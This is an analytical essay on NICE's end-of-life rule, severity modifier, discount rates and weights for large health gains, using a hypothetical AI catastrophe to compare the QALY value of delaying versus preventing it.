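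The committee approved the drug, with Pfizer supplying the first course free. Members conceded that they might be valuing the benefit at the upper end of what was plausible. They also said that the weights needed to justify £72,000 and £105,000 per QALY would be too great, so the highest weight they would accept was below 2.4.

NICE refused the other three kidney cancer drugs, and their makers' appeal failed in August 2009. In *Kidney cancer drug access* (2009), Cancer Research UK criticised the companies for not changing their prices and NICE for how it had interpreted the rule for one of the drugs, bevacizumab. The extra weight made some expensive drugs acceptable, but it did not oblige NICE to approve every drug that added a few months of life, whatever its price.

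### Is a dying patient's month worth more?

Andrew Dillon, then chief executive of NICE, defended the draft rule by saying that patients and the public place considerable value on extending life when death is close. Dixon and colleagues distinguish two readings of this claim. Patients may value time more when they have little of it left, in which case ordinary QALYs understate a drug's benefit to them. Or the public may want to favour dying patients even if they benefit no more than others would, which is a claim about fairness.

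Dixon and colleagues reviewed 17 papers relevant to the claim about patients, in which people valued the same state of health over shorter and longer periods before death. If length of life matters more when time is short, people with less time left should be less willing to trade some of it for better health, and the quality weight should rise. The results were inconsistent, and where the weights rose, they typically rose by less than 0.03. For a patient with a weight of 0.7, a rise of 0.03 is an increase of about 4%, whereas the end-of-life rule allowed about 70%.

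These studies compare length with quality of life for one person, so they cannot show whether a month means more to someone with a year left than to someone with forty. A defender of the rule could still argue that it does, but would need other evidence, and NICE had little.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that the time since a terminal diagnosis may matter more than the time left. Someone who has just learned that they are dying may badly want a few months to put their affairs in order, while a frail 95-year-old with the same life expectancy may have done so long ago. People who suddenly learned of a coming AI catastrophe might likewise want time for a reconciliation or a long-postponed trip, but they would have little reason to write a will or save for their children if everyone was going to die together.

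The evidence for the claim about fairness was no better. Richards relied on the opinions of the people he consulted, whom Dixon and colleagues call a highly selective group. NICE also considered a November 2008 meeting at which its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public, discussed when to go above the normal threshold. Ten months after the rule came into force, Dixon and colleagues looked for studies of how much extra weight the public would give to QALYs at the end of life, and found none that had estimated it directly.

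*NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) includes the rule among the "decision-rules of unclear provenance" that replaced NICE's looser ethical principles. Charlton notes that NICE had applied it only to cancer drugs. The conditions did not mention cancer, and other diseases also leave people with less than two years to live, but cancer drugs had caused the dispute.

In one respect, the rule was less unfair than it looks. Dixon and colleagues objected that having less than two years left hardly singles out a special group, since everybody reaches that point. But this also means that most people would forgo some other care earlier in life and benefit from the rule at the end. Even so, someone dividing a fixed amount of healthcare across their own life might well prefer a hip replacement at 65 to three more months at 85.

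NICE's other argument for the rule was that it would support innovation. Drugs for small groups of patients with incurable illnesses have small markets, and NICE wanted companies to keep developing them because the NHS might benefit in the long term. This is a reason to pay more than a drug's immediate benefit is worth, but it applies to any promising drug with a small market, including one that relieves pain or cures a rare childhood disease. According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), NICE later concluded that a special allowance for innovation lacked moral and empirical justification, and that a drug's measured effect on patients captured its value better.

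### What other patients lost

When the NHS spends £50,000 on one more QALY for a dying patient, it cannot spend that money on anyone else. In a study of where NICE's threshold should lie, Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) estimated how much health other patients lose as a result. They compared what local health bodies across England spent on different groups of diseases with how many people died of those diseases. From this they worked out how many deaths a change in spending would cause or prevent, converted the deaths into years of life, and added estimates of quality of life to get QALYs.

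Their central estimate was the £12,936 per QALY mentioned in the first section. At £50,000 per QALY, the arithmetic is:

£50,000 ÷ £12,936 = 3.9 QALYs lost for each QALY gained

The net loss is 2.9 QALYs. Counting the QALY gained as 1.7 does not make up for it, because other patients lose 3.9. Someone who accepted both the weight of 1.7 and Claxton and colleagues' estimate would pay no more than about £22,000 per QALY for an end-of-life drug (1.7 × £12,936), which is less than NICE was willing to pay for many ordinary treatments. For each patient given sunitinib, the NHS gave up about 2.4 QALYs elsewhere to gain roughly 0.64.

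The estimate is uncertain because Claxton and colleagues had to infer much of spending's effect on quality of life, which spending data do not record. But they estimated a 97% chance that the true figure was below £30,000, and they thought their central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

Vallejo-Torres and colleagues report that later studies with different methods and data still put the cost of a QALY in the NHS at around £13,000, which implies a loss of 3.8 QALYs for each one gained at £50,000. They warn against just adding inflation to the old estimate. The figure depends on which care the NHS cuts and how much the affected patients needed it, and a price index measures neither. *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers* uses a slightly higher figure, £15,000, which would reduce the loss to 3.3 QALYs.

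That paper also contains the best reply to this criticism. A drug gets cheaper when its patent expires, and it may then give patients far more health than the money would buy elsewhere. The calculation above counts only the expensive years. In the paper's worked example, the later gains make up for the earlier losses as long as the NHS pays no more than about £50,000 per QALY while the patent lasts. The example covers only one invented drug, and a real one may become obsolete before its price falls. Still, it suggests that a limit of £50,000 may do less harm over a drug's lifetime than the ratio of 3.9 to 1 implies.

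Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite an estimate that the drugs the UK funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs. That figure covers new drugs in general, so end-of-life drugs account for only part of it. They also cite a forecast about the 2025 trade deal that led to the higher threshold. It found that spending an extra £1 billion a year on medicines could lead to about 4,500 more deaths and a loss of nearly 120,000 QALYs annually. That is one QALY lost for roughly every £8,400 spent, which implies that cuts do even more damage than Claxton and colleagues' central estimate suggests.

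The patients who lose out when the NHS pays for a drug like sunitinib rarely know it. A kidney cancer patient can picket NICE over a particular drug, but someone whose tumour grew while they waited for a scan has no way of connecting the delay to spending on that drug.

Shortly before the 2010 election, David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, went further than NICE by promising a Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer drugs that patients could not otherwise get, including many that NICE had refused. Timmins and colleagues report that the fund was costing more than £400 million a year by 2014–15, and that nobody had collected the data needed to tell whether it helped patients live longer. At £12,936 per QALY, £400 million would have bought other patients about 31,000 QALYs.

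### The example under a weight of 1.7

Without action, everyone in the example has 18 months to live, which is under the 24-month limit. The delay adds twelve months, well over the three-month minimum. But the 2009 version of the rule also required a small patient population, so a delay affecting eight billion people would have failed it. NICE dropped that condition in 2016, and the delay would have passed after that if a committee had accepted the evidence. No real pause in AI development could produce evidence comparable to sunitinib's trial, and even with that trial the committee had to choose between estimates of £29,400 and £105,000 per QALY. The example avoids this difficulty by assuming that the catastrophe is certain. That assumption matters more under the severity modifier, which replaced the rule in 2022.

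Everyone in the example is in full health, so counting the added time at full quality changes nothing. The result depends only on the weight of 1.7 and what it applies to.

| QALYs that get the weight of 1.7 | Delay | Prevention | Delay's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38.5 | 2.6% |
| All QALYs from the delay and from prevention | 1.7 | 65.5 | 2.6% |
| Only those from the delay | 1.7 | 38.5 | 4.4% |

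The natural reading is that both delay and prevention get the extra weight, because prevention helps the same people and also extends their lives by more than three months. A cure for kidney cancer would have met the same two conditions that sunitinib did.

NICE wrote the rule for patients with incurable illnesses. If prevention is possible, the "illness" is curable and the delay would not qualify, so a campaigner could not use this restriction to claim the extra weight for the delay alone. A better argument is that the months just after the original date of death are especially valuable, however long the person goes on to live. That would justify weighting the first extra year under both options, which would make prevention worth 39.2 QALYs (1.7 + 37.5) and the delay's share 4.3%.

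The extra weight helps much more when the delay is compared with other spending. The project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the delay yields 8,000 QALYs on average. A payer with a limit of £30,000 per QALY would spend up to £240 million on it, and one who applied the end-of-life limit of £50,000 would spend up to £400 million. The delay would gain the same advantage over a migraine drug or a hip replacement, but none over a cancer drug that already gets the extra weight.

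The objection about other patients applies here too. If the £400 million came out of the NHS budget, other patients would lose about 31,000 QALYs in exchange for an expected 8,000. To avoid a net loss, the payer could spend at most about £103 million, or £176 million if each QALY from the delay counts as 1.7. These limits assume that the care the NHS gives up would have had its usual benefits. If everyone were going to die in 18 months, much of that care would be wasted, and a higher limit would be justified.

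If a funder accepts that time near death is worth more, the rule gives some reason to pay more for a delay than for the same number of QALYs elsewhere. It gives no reason to treat a delay as equal to prevention. The committee that approved sunitinib thought a weight of 2.4 was too high. To match prevention's 38.5 QALYs, the delay's one QALY would need a weight of 38.5 that prevention did not get, equivalent to paying £1.2 million per QALY.

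## NICE's severity modifier and the problem of an uncertain catastrophe

Under the end-of-life rule, a drug for a cancer patient with 18 months to live could get extra weight, but one for somebody with cystic fibrosis who faced decades of poor health could not. The severity modifier, which replaced the rule in January 2022, depends on how much future health an illness takes away, whether quickly or slowly. An AI catastrophe that is certain to kill everyone in 18 months would count as very severe on this measure, but it is much harder to classify one that only might happen.

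### From nearness of death to health lost

NICE had defended the end-of-life rule by saying that the public valued extra time for dying people. NICE's *Review of methods for health technology evaluation programmes* (2021) found little support for this, but better evidence that people favour treatments for severe diseases, whether or not the patient is about to die. According to the Office of Health Economics (OHE), critics also thought the old conditions were too narrow and objected that they ignored improvements in quality of life. For example, a drug that spared a dying patient months of pain without extending their life got no extra weight.

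The new rule covers illnesses that the old one left out. NICE's examples include cystic fibrosis, hepatitis D and some cancers, such as leukaemia and the brain tumour glioma.

### Absolute and proportional shortfall

Analysts measure severity by comparing two QALY totals. Qh is the total that an average person of the patients' age and sex can expect over the rest of their life, and Qc is the total that the patients can expect with the care the NHS already offers.

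absolute shortfall = Qh − Qc

proportional shortfall = (Qh − Qc) ÷ Qh

Analysts discount both totals at 3.5% a year, so a QALY in twenty years' time counts for about half as much as one today. The committee then multiplies the QALYs that a treatment gains by one of three weights:

| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 12 QALYs | under 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to under 18 QALYs | 85% to under 95% |
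| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 95% or more |

If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's normal range, a weight of 1.2 has the same effect as raising the threshold to £42,000, and a weight of 1.7 as raising it to £59,500.

Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives the example of patients aged 20 who will live to 70 at half of full health instead of to 80 in full health. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, so the absolute shortfall is 35 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 58%. Wailoo leaves out discounting to keep the example simple. Discounting at 3.5% a year reduces the totals to about 12 and 25 QALYs, and the absolute shortfall to about 13. The severity weight is then 1.2, rather than the 1.7 that applies to a shortfall of 35.

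The two measures can rank patients very differently by who is worse off. Suppose one illness leaves an 85-year-old with 0.2 QALYs instead of 4, and another leaves a 30-year-old with 10 instead of 21. The 85-year-old loses 3.8 QALYs, or 95% of the total, and gets a weight of 1.7. The 30-year-old loses 11 QALYs, nearly three times as many, but gets no extra weight because 11 is below the 12-QALY threshold and 52% is below the 85% threshold.

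### Cut-offs that fit the budget

NICE set these cut-offs so that the new rule would cost about the same as the old end-of-life rule, because extra money for severe illness comes out of other patients' care. It did not derive them from public values. Analysts worked out the shortfalls behind 364 past decisions, and NICE chose cut-offs and weights that kept the average weight per decision roughly the same as under the old rule.

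Other combinations of weights would have met the same aim. In 2021, NICE also consulted on weights of 1.25 and 1.5, which would have favoured moderately severe illnesses, which are more numerous. It acknowledged then that it had no research on which to base the size of the weights. A study meant to provide that research began its main phase in January 2026 and should report by the end of 2027, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

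Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues (2026), in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, checked the result against 555 decisions from 2009 to 2024. They calculated that the severity modifier would have given the 464 older decisions an average weight of 1.116. The 91 decisions made under the new rule averaged 1.125, and the difference was not statistically significant. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), the end-of-life rule had given the older decisions an average of 1.122, so the average barely changed when the severity modifier replaced it.

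Drug companies had complained that the new rule was less generous, and NICE's review partly supports this. Its staff estimated that the same 91 decisions would have received an average weight of 1.169 under the end-of-life rule. If so, the severity modifier added about a quarter less weight than the old rule would have. NICE thinks 1.169 is more likely to be too high than too low.

The evidence that the change was cost-neutral is fairly weak. NICE estimates that it would need more than 400 new decisions to detect a difference of 0.05 in the average weight. Wailoo and colleagues could not calculate shortfalls for over a third of the older decisions. Their method also counts each decision equally, although a drug for 20,000 patients costs the NHS far more than one for 200. NICE funded the study and employs four of its six authors, and the study needed NICE's confidential data.

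Wailoo and colleagues found that 91% of the 81 older decisions that met the end-of-life conditions would have received extra weight under the severity modifier. But 58 of the 81 would have received a weight of 1.2, and only 16 would have received the 1.7 that the end-of-life rule had allowed for all of them. NICE refused Enhertu, a drug for about 1,000 women with advanced breast cancer, even after applying the severity modifier. It blamed the price, and says nobody can assume that the old rule would have given the drug a weight of 1.7.

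The new rule also treats age differently. With one exception, earlier decisions that met the end-of-life conditions concerned patients whose average age was at least 37, while those with an absolute shortfall above 18 QALYs all concerned patients whose average age was below 20. Younger adults can also reach 18, but only if an illness takes away most of their remaining health. From their early sixties, people normally can't reach even 12, because they have fewer than 12 discounted QALYs left to lose. They can then qualify only through the proportional measure, which decides the weight in most appraisals.

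### Priority to the worse off

The usual moral argument for extra weight is that a benefit matters more if the recipient is worse off. People who accept this still have to decide whether to judge how badly off someone is by their present suffering, the future they are about to lose, or their life as a whole.

The "fair innings" argument concerns a person's whole life. In the philosopher John Harris's 1985 version, people who have reached old age should not have their lives prolonged at the expense of people who have not. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, developed the idea for health economics. On this view, everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, perhaps seventy years, so a person who dies at 25 has been cheated in a way that a person who dies at 85 has not.

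Williams wanted to count the quality of those years as well as their number, so someone who has been ill since childhood is further from a fair innings than a healthy person of the same age. Economists can turn this into weights on QALYs. *QALYs and ageism* (2000) describes these weights as reflecting people's willingness to give up some total health for a more equal distribution. The weights fall with age because people who have survived longer can expect more lifetime QALYs.

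The obvious objection is that this discriminates against old people. Williams accepted that it would do so more than maximising QALYs does. A defender can reply that, unlike with race or sex, everyone who lives long enough belongs to both the favoured and the unfavoured group. That seems a good reply to the complaint that the rule treats some people as inferior, but an 80-year-old who needs treatment now would still get lower priority.

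The length of a fair innings is also hard to define. Life expectancy at birth is a common choice, but *The fair innings argument and increasing life spans* objects that it gives no adequate basis for an equal distribution between generations. If medicine could slow ageing, death at seventy might come to seem early. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2018) dispute the idea, often attached to the fair innings argument, that longer lives unfairly burden the young.

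The severity modifier ignores past health, so it is not a fair innings rule, although absolute shortfall tends to favour the same people as such a rule would. Two 50-year-olds with the same prognosis get the same weight, even if one has been healthy until now and the other has been ill since birth.

### The example with a certain catastrophe

At a discount rate of 3.5%, T years in full health are worth (1 − e^(−0.035 × T)) ÷ 0.035 QALYs. The example then looks like this:

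| | Years left | Discounted QALYs left |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 40 | 21.53 |
| Nobody acts | 1.5 | 1.46 |
| Delay | 2.5 | 2.39 |

The absolute shortfall is 21.53 − 1.46, or 20.1 QALYs, and the proportional shortfall is 93%. The proportional shortfall alone would give a weight of 1.2, but the absolute shortfall gives 1.7, so 1.7 applies.

This result depends on the assumption of full health, which made little difference in the first section. If every year had a quality weight of 0.85, the absolute shortfall would fall to 17.1 QALYs. The proportional shortfall would still be 93%, because both totals shrink by the same proportion, so the severity weight would be 1.2 rather than 1.7. The severity weight changes at a quality weight of just under 0.9. On NICE's new quality weights, the 62-year-olds in Wailoo's worked example average about 0.84 over the rest of their lives. Younger people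 average more, but a realistic population with 40 years ahead would probably just miss the 1.7 severity weight.

NICE's switch to the new quality weights seldom affects real treatments this much. Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava (2026) recalculated 39 past decisions in *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* and found that only one would have changed category, with its severity weight falling from 1.7 to 1.2.

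The weight also depends on age. If it were calculated separately for each age group, people with more than about 33 healthy years ahead would get a weight of 1.7, those with 12 to 33 would get 1.2, and those with fewer than 12 would get no extra weight.

A more distant catastrophe can still count as severe. One that was certain to come in ten years would have failed the end-of-life rule's 24-month condition, but the absolute shortfall would be 13.1 QALYs, which carries a weight of 1.2.

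### The example with a 10% risk

Now suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in 18 months and otherwise never happens. On average, people can expect:

0.1 × 1.46 + 0.9 × 21.53 = 19.5 QALYs

The absolute shortfall is 2.0 QALYs and the proportional shortfall is 9%, so no extra weight applies. The weight would rise to 1.2 only if the probability of catastrophe reached 60%, and to 1.7 only if it reached 90%.

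Averaging in this way follows NICE's method. Wailoo's guide defines shortfall as the difference between mean QALYs with the condition and mean QALYs without it. If an illness kills half its patients at once and leaves the other half unharmed, the proportional shortfall is 50%. If each patient would otherwise have had 40 healthy years, the absolute shortfall is 10.8 QALYs and the weight is 1, even though half the patients lose all 40 years.

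However, NICE averages over people who have the condition, since its manual defines severity as the future health lost by "people living with the condition". For kidney cancer, that means patients with a diagnosis, not everyone who might develop the disease. If the condition is a 10% risk of an AI catastrophe, it is unclear who has it, because everyone alive is at risk but nobody has a diagnosis.

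### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

A funder should judge severity either by people's prospects before anyone knows whether the catastrophe will happen, or by how badly off they will be if it does, depending on which view one takes. On the second view, all the QALYs gained from the delay should get a weight of 1.7, even if the catastrophe is only 10% likely, because the delay helps people only in the futures where they would otherwise have died.

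Vaccination shows the problem with judging severity by people's prospects. Suppose a disease will strike 100 people out of 1,000 and leave each of them with 18 months instead of 40 healthy years. Curing the 100 patients after diagnosis would gain about 2,000 discounted QALYs. With a severity weight of 1.7, a health service paying £25,000 per QALY would spend up to £85 million on the cure. Vaccinating all 1,000 shortly beforehand would gain the same QALYs for the same 100 people, but each of the 1,000 has only a 10% risk, so the weight would be 1 and the service would spend only up to £50 million. It seems perverse to pay £35 million more to cure people of a disease than to prevent it.

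A diagnostic test has a similarly odd effect. A person with a fatal tumour is severely ill before the scan, even if the doctor puts the chance of a tumour at only 10%. The scan informs the doctor without changing how much health the patient stands to lose. Much of the uncertainty about AI may be of this kind. If the systems companies are now building will turn out to be lethal, people are already like patients with an undetected tumour, and a forecaster's 10% reflects only a lack of knowledge about those systems.

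There is still a case for judging severity by prospects, because a funder has to act on what it knows now. Suppose £1 million can go either to a kidney cancer patient who will almost certainly die within 18 months or to reducing a 10% risk for someone else. The cancer patient can reasonably say that their situation is worse, because they can expect fewer than two discounted QALYs while the other person can expect 19.5.

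Judging by outcomes would also give the extra weight to many ordinary measures. Seat belts save some people who would have died at 20, losing far more than 18 QALYs each, and so do fire alarms and road crossings. NICE has always said that extra weight should be exceptional. If most life-saving measures got a weight of 1.7 and the budget stayed the same, NICE would have to lower the threshold, and severely ill patients would lose most of their advantage.

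NICE has not settled how to treat prevention. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines* (2026), a conference abstract on using the severity modifier more widely, lists preventive treatments and public health among the unresolved problems.

An AI catastrophe differs from the vaccination case because it would kill either everyone or no one. The disease leaves 900 people healthy and 100 dying, so a concern for equality gives a reason to help the 100. The catastrophe would leave no survivors better off than its victims, though some victims would have had longer lives than others. People who give extra weight to severe illness only because they dislike inequality therefore have less reason to do so here, but those who think a year matters more to someone whose life has been short, whatever happens to others, have as much reason as before.

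If the aim is to give priority to people who would lose most, outcomes seem the better basis, because the vaccination example is hard to rebut. But using them would mean changing NICE's rule. A campaigner who applies the current rule cannot claim a weight of 1.7 for a 10% risk.

The probability of the catastrophe changes the spending limit more than this dispute does. If the catastrophe is certain, the project with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the delay gives an average of about 7,500 QALYs after discounting. A payer applying NICE's £25,000 per QALY and a severity weight of 1.7 would spend up to about £320 million on it. If the catastrophe is 10% likely, the average gain is about 750 QALYs, and the limit falls to about £19 million if severity depends on prospects or £32 million if it depends on outcomes.

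### Why the delay's share stays the same

The severity modifier's weight depends on how severe the illness is, whatever the treatment achieves, so it multiplies the QALYs from delay and prevention equally, as the end-of-life rule does. In the example with a certain catastrophe, it raises the delay's discounted QALYs from 0.93 to 1.6 and prevention's from 20.1 to 34.1. The delay's QALYs remain 4.6% of prevention's, and the rise from 2.6% comes entirely from discounting.

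Separate weights for each age group would slightly reduce the delay's value relative to prevention. A child with 70 years ahead and an older person with 10 would each gain one year from the delay, but the child would gain far more from prevention and also get the higher weight of 1.7. For the two together, the delay's value would fall from 5.9% to 5.2% of prevention's.

The moral idea behind the rule gives a different result. If a year matters more to people who have had fewer years, the first extra year after the original date of death should count for more than the thirty-eighth, when the person has already lived much longer. NICE's single multiplier does not reflect this. Suppose someone aged 30 would otherwise live to 70, and the value of each further year is inversely proportional to the healthy years they have already had, so that a year at 30 counts twice as much as a year at 60. Without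 discounting, the delay is then worth 3.9% as much as prevention. If a year at 30 counts four times as much, the figure is 5.6%.

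## NICE's concessions to cures: a lower discount rate and extra weight for large gains

Discounting raised the delay's credit from 2.6% to 4.6% in the severity calculation. It barely reduces the measured benefit of a drug that adds a few months of life, but it can remove more than half of the measured benefit of curing a child. NICE makes up for this by allowing a lower discount rate for some treatments that restore people to health for decades, and by giving extra weight to very large gains for patients with very rare diseases.

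### How discounting works against cures

To discount a benefit, analysts divide it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly rate and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. At NICE's usual rate of 3.5%, a year in full health counts as 0.71 QALYs if it comes in ten years and 0.25 if it comes in forty.

Suppose a cure costs £1 million and gives 70 healthy years to a child who would otherwise die now. A drug for adults costs £50,000 and gives each patient two healthy years.

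| Discount rate | QALYs from the cure | Cost per QALY | QALYs from the drug | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | £14,300 | 2 | £25,000 |
| 1.5% | 43.3 | £23,100 | 1.97 | £25,400 |
| 3.5% | 26.1 | £38,300 | 1.93 | £25,900 |

Without discounting, the cure is much better value than the drug. At a 3.5% discount rate, the cure costs more than £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range, while the drug stays near the bottom. The health service pays for the cure at the start, so discounting reduces its benefit but not its cost.

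Prevention has the same problem, since a vaccine given today may prevent an illness decades later. *How should NICE assess future costs and health benefits?*, a report to NICE, called it odd that economists use a method that can favour treatment over prevention, despite the well-known saying that prevention is better than cure.

### Why later health counts for less

NICE took its 3.5% discount rate from the Treasury. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) divides the rate into 0.5 percentage points for impatience, 1 point for the risk of disasters that appraisals normally leave out, and 2 points because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

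The 2 points for rising wealth make little sense for health, because a year of life will not be worth less to people when they have more money. HM Treasury therefore leaves out those 2 points and discounts health at 1.5%, but NICE applies the full 3.5% to both costs and health.

### The exception for cures

The exception began with mifamurtide, a drug for osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects children and young adults. According to PharmaTimes' *Cost moves lead to NICE U-turn on Takeda's Mepact*, the committee estimated that about seven more patients would survive for every 100 treated, and regarded these additional survivors as effectively cured. The drug cost about £57,000 per QALY at the usual discount rate of 3.5%. Discounting its health benefits at 1.5%, but its costs still at 3.5%, lowered the figure to £36,000. NICE amended its methods to allow this in *Osteosarcoma* (2011),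 and the committee approved the drug.

Today, committees may consider a discount rate of 1.5% for both costs and health if patients would die or live with very severe impairment without the treatment, the treatment will probably make them completely healthy or close to it, and the improvement is expected to last for a very long time.

Until the 2022 manual, "a very long time" normally meant at least 30 years, which made one year matter far too much. Thirty healthy years discounted at 1.5% come to 24.2 QALYs, while 29 years at 3.5% come to 18.2, so the thirtieth year added almost six QALYs. NICE proposed dropping the 30-year minimum in 2021 because it raised a possible equality problem, presumably for older patients. Committees now use their judgement, but the QALY total still jumps at whatever minimum they choose.

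### The neuroblastoma appraisal

Dinutuximab beta treats neuroblastoma, an aggressive cancer that mainly affects children. According to NICE's *Information about dinutuximab beta*, an average course had a list price of £152,200, though the NHS got a confidential discount.

The main trial could not show how much better dinutuximab beta was than isotretinoin, the older treatment, because all 379 patients received dinutuximab beta. Researchers thought it unethical to withhold the drug after a closely related one, dinutuximab alpha, had worked. The manufacturer instead compared these patients with those who had taken isotretinoin in the dinutuximab alpha trial. NICE's *Committee discussion* reports that the death rate over nearly six years was 37% lower with dinutuximab beta.

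It was harder to tell whether the benefit would last. The manufacturer assumed that it would, and doctors told the committee that relapses after five years were rare. But in the trial of dinutuximab alpha, the survival curves of the two groups began to converge after five years. Some patients relapsed between five and ten years after treatment, mostly in the group given the drug. The committee therefore preferred to assume that survivors were cured only after ten years, and also looked at results for other cut-offs.

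The committee still accepted the 1.5% rate. It relied on earlier reasoning about dinutuximab alpha, which "could be considered to cure neuroblastoma in a small proportion of patients". The average gain from dinutuximab beta was only three to five years, but the gain varied greatly between patients. For example, if a drug saves eight more children in every 100 and each gains 50 years, the average gain across all 100 is four years.

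NICE judges severity by averaging over everyone with the condition, but here it applied the lower discount rate to all of the drug's benefits because of a few possible cures. A similar argument could justify using the lower rate for a project with a small chance of preventing an AI catastrophe.

Even with a 1.5% discount rate and the reduced price, the drug cost more than £40,000 per QALY, above the £30,000 limit at the time. The committee approved it after also considering how rare and severe the disease was, how much survival might improve, and which benefits were missing from the model.

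### How often NICE accepts the lower rate

Few treatments qualify for the 1.5% discount rate. In *Determinants of the Acceptance of the NICE Non-Reference Case 1.5% Discount Rate*, Maloney and Afentou searched appraisals from January 2007 to March 2026 and found 14 that mentioned it in their final guidance. Four met NICE's criteria. These were mostly for treatments for children or for patients with extremely rare diseases, and had strong evidence of lasting benefit.

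Committees turned down the rate in the other ten for several reasons. Some analyses used different rates for costs and health. Some diseases had already done irreversible damage, so patients could not return to full health. Other cases had too little evidence that the benefits would last.

NICE's separate programme for very rare diseases has also been cautious about the lower discount rate. By May 2019, it had discussed the rate in three evaluations and partly accepted it in one, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament.

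NICE usually still recommends treatments that fail the criteria for the lower discount rate. It recommended 13 of the 14 treatments (93%), so it must have approved at least nine of the ten that failed.

NICE estimates that its approach to cures lets the NHS pay prices about 10% higher on average. That seems low for a treatment that actually cures children. In the invented example above, lowering the discount rate from 3.5% to 1.5% would justify a 66% higher price.

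### Should everyone get 1.5%?

If the Treasury is right that growing wealth is no reason to discount health, the lower rate should apply to all treatments. NICE agreed in 2021 that the best available evidence supported 1.5% for both costs and health. It kept 3.5% because of the possible effects on NHS spending, and said wider policy discussions had to come first.

O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021), in *NICE's Discounting Review*, had identified the main obstacle seven months earlier. A lower discount rate reduces the cost per QALY of many new treatments, so more of them fall below the threshold, but the NHS has no extra money to pay for them. NICE might therefore have to lower the threshold too, and the government had promised the drug industry not to change it before the end of 2023. O'Mahony and colleagues suggested that committees could instead work towards the lower end of the existing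 threshold range.

That promise has expired, but the discount rate is still 3.5% and the cost-effectiveness threshold has gone up. The higher threshold has just made new drugs easier to approve, and cutting the rate now would make them easier still to approve.

It is unclear how far the threshold would need to fall. In NICE's small sample of past appraisals, cutting the discount rate to 1.5% lowered the cost per QALY by an average of 9%. But O'Mahony and colleagues point out that discounting hardly affects Claxton and colleagues' estimate of what the NHS spends to gain a QALY, which is £12,936 without discounting and £13,142 with it. They find the difference surprisingly small and want it investigated.

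O'Mahony and colleagues support a 1.5% discount rate for everyone but oppose a special rate for cures. They argue that if NICE wants to favour some treatments, it should give them an explicit weight. This seems right, because a discount rate should reflect how society compares health now with health later, and that comparison does not depend on whether a patient has cancer or diabetes. A special rate also makes it hard to see how much extra NICE is paying for a cure.

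Their case for 1.5% has weakened a little, because they based it on the government's cost of borrowing, which has since risen. After inflation, that cost was below zero when they wrote, but Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, put it at slightly over 2%. They advise the Treasury to use 3% for most projects and to abolish the separate rate for health. However, they would also let the monetary value of health rise over time, with about 2% a year as an acceptable default. The effective discount rate on health would then be only about 1%, so their advice gives little support to NICE's 3.5%.

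### Extra weight for large gains

NICE does give an explicit weight to large gains, but only for very rare diseases. Treatments in its highly specialised technologies programme have a threshold of £100,000 per QALY instead of £25,000 to £35,000. If there is compelling evidence of a large benefit, the committee multiplies the QALYs by a weight that depends on how many each patient gains over a lifetime. Between 10 and 30 QALYs, the weight is:

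weight = 1 + (QALYs gained − 10) ÷ 10

It is 1 for smaller gains and 3 for larger ones. The amounts below follow from the formula.

| QALYs gained per patient | Weight | Highest normal cost per QALY | Highest normal price per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| 10 | 1 | £100,000 | £1 million |
| 20 | 2 | £200,000 | £4 million |
| 30 | 3 | £300,000 | £9 million |
| 40 | 3 | £300,000 | £12 million |

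The extra weight for large gains depends on how much the treatment achieves, not on how ill the patients are, as with the end-of-life rule and the severity modifier. It can therefore distinguish between a cure and a short extension of life for the same patient. It also means that the value of a given total of QALYs depends on how they are divided among patients. NICE would normally accept a price of up to £9 million to give one patient 30 QALYs, but only £3 million in total to give three patients 10 each.

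NICE says it set the higher thresholds because it is hard to develop medicines and gather evidence when there are very few patients. That is a reason to start at £100,000, but it doesn't explain why the weight should rise with the size of the gain. The formula also has an odd result near its upper limit, where a thirtieth QALY raises the highest acceptable price by £590,000 but a thirty-first raises it by only £300,000.

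### The example under both rules

The programme's rules cover only rare diseases, so they would not apply to AI catastrophe. A funder could still adopt the principle that large gains deserve extra weight.

| Rule | Delay | Prevention | Delay's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | 38.5 | 2.6% |
| Discounting at 3.5% | 0.93 | 20.1 | 4.6% |
| Discounting at 1.5% | 0.97 | 28.6 | 3.4% |
| Weight for large gains, no discounting | 1 | 115.5 | 0.9% |

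Ordinary discounting favours the delay because its benefit comes within 30 months, while most of prevention's benefit is decades away. The 1.5% rate removes more than half of that advantage. The weight for large gains then lowers the delay's credit to well below the original 2.6%, because prevention gets a weight of 3 and the delay gets 1. A delay would have to last more than ten years to receive any extra weight.

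NICE's manual does not specify whether committees should discount the gain before working out the weight. If they discounted it at 3.5%, prevention's 20.1 QALYs would get a weight of 2, and the delay's credit would be 2.3%.

It is better to use the same discount rate for delay and prevention. A strict reading of the 1.5% exception would apply it only to prevention, because one extra year is not a lasting return to health. The delay's credit would then be 3.3% (0.93 ÷ 28.6). But the same twelve months would count for 0.93 QALYs if they came from a delay and 0.97 if they came from prevention, which is hard to defend.

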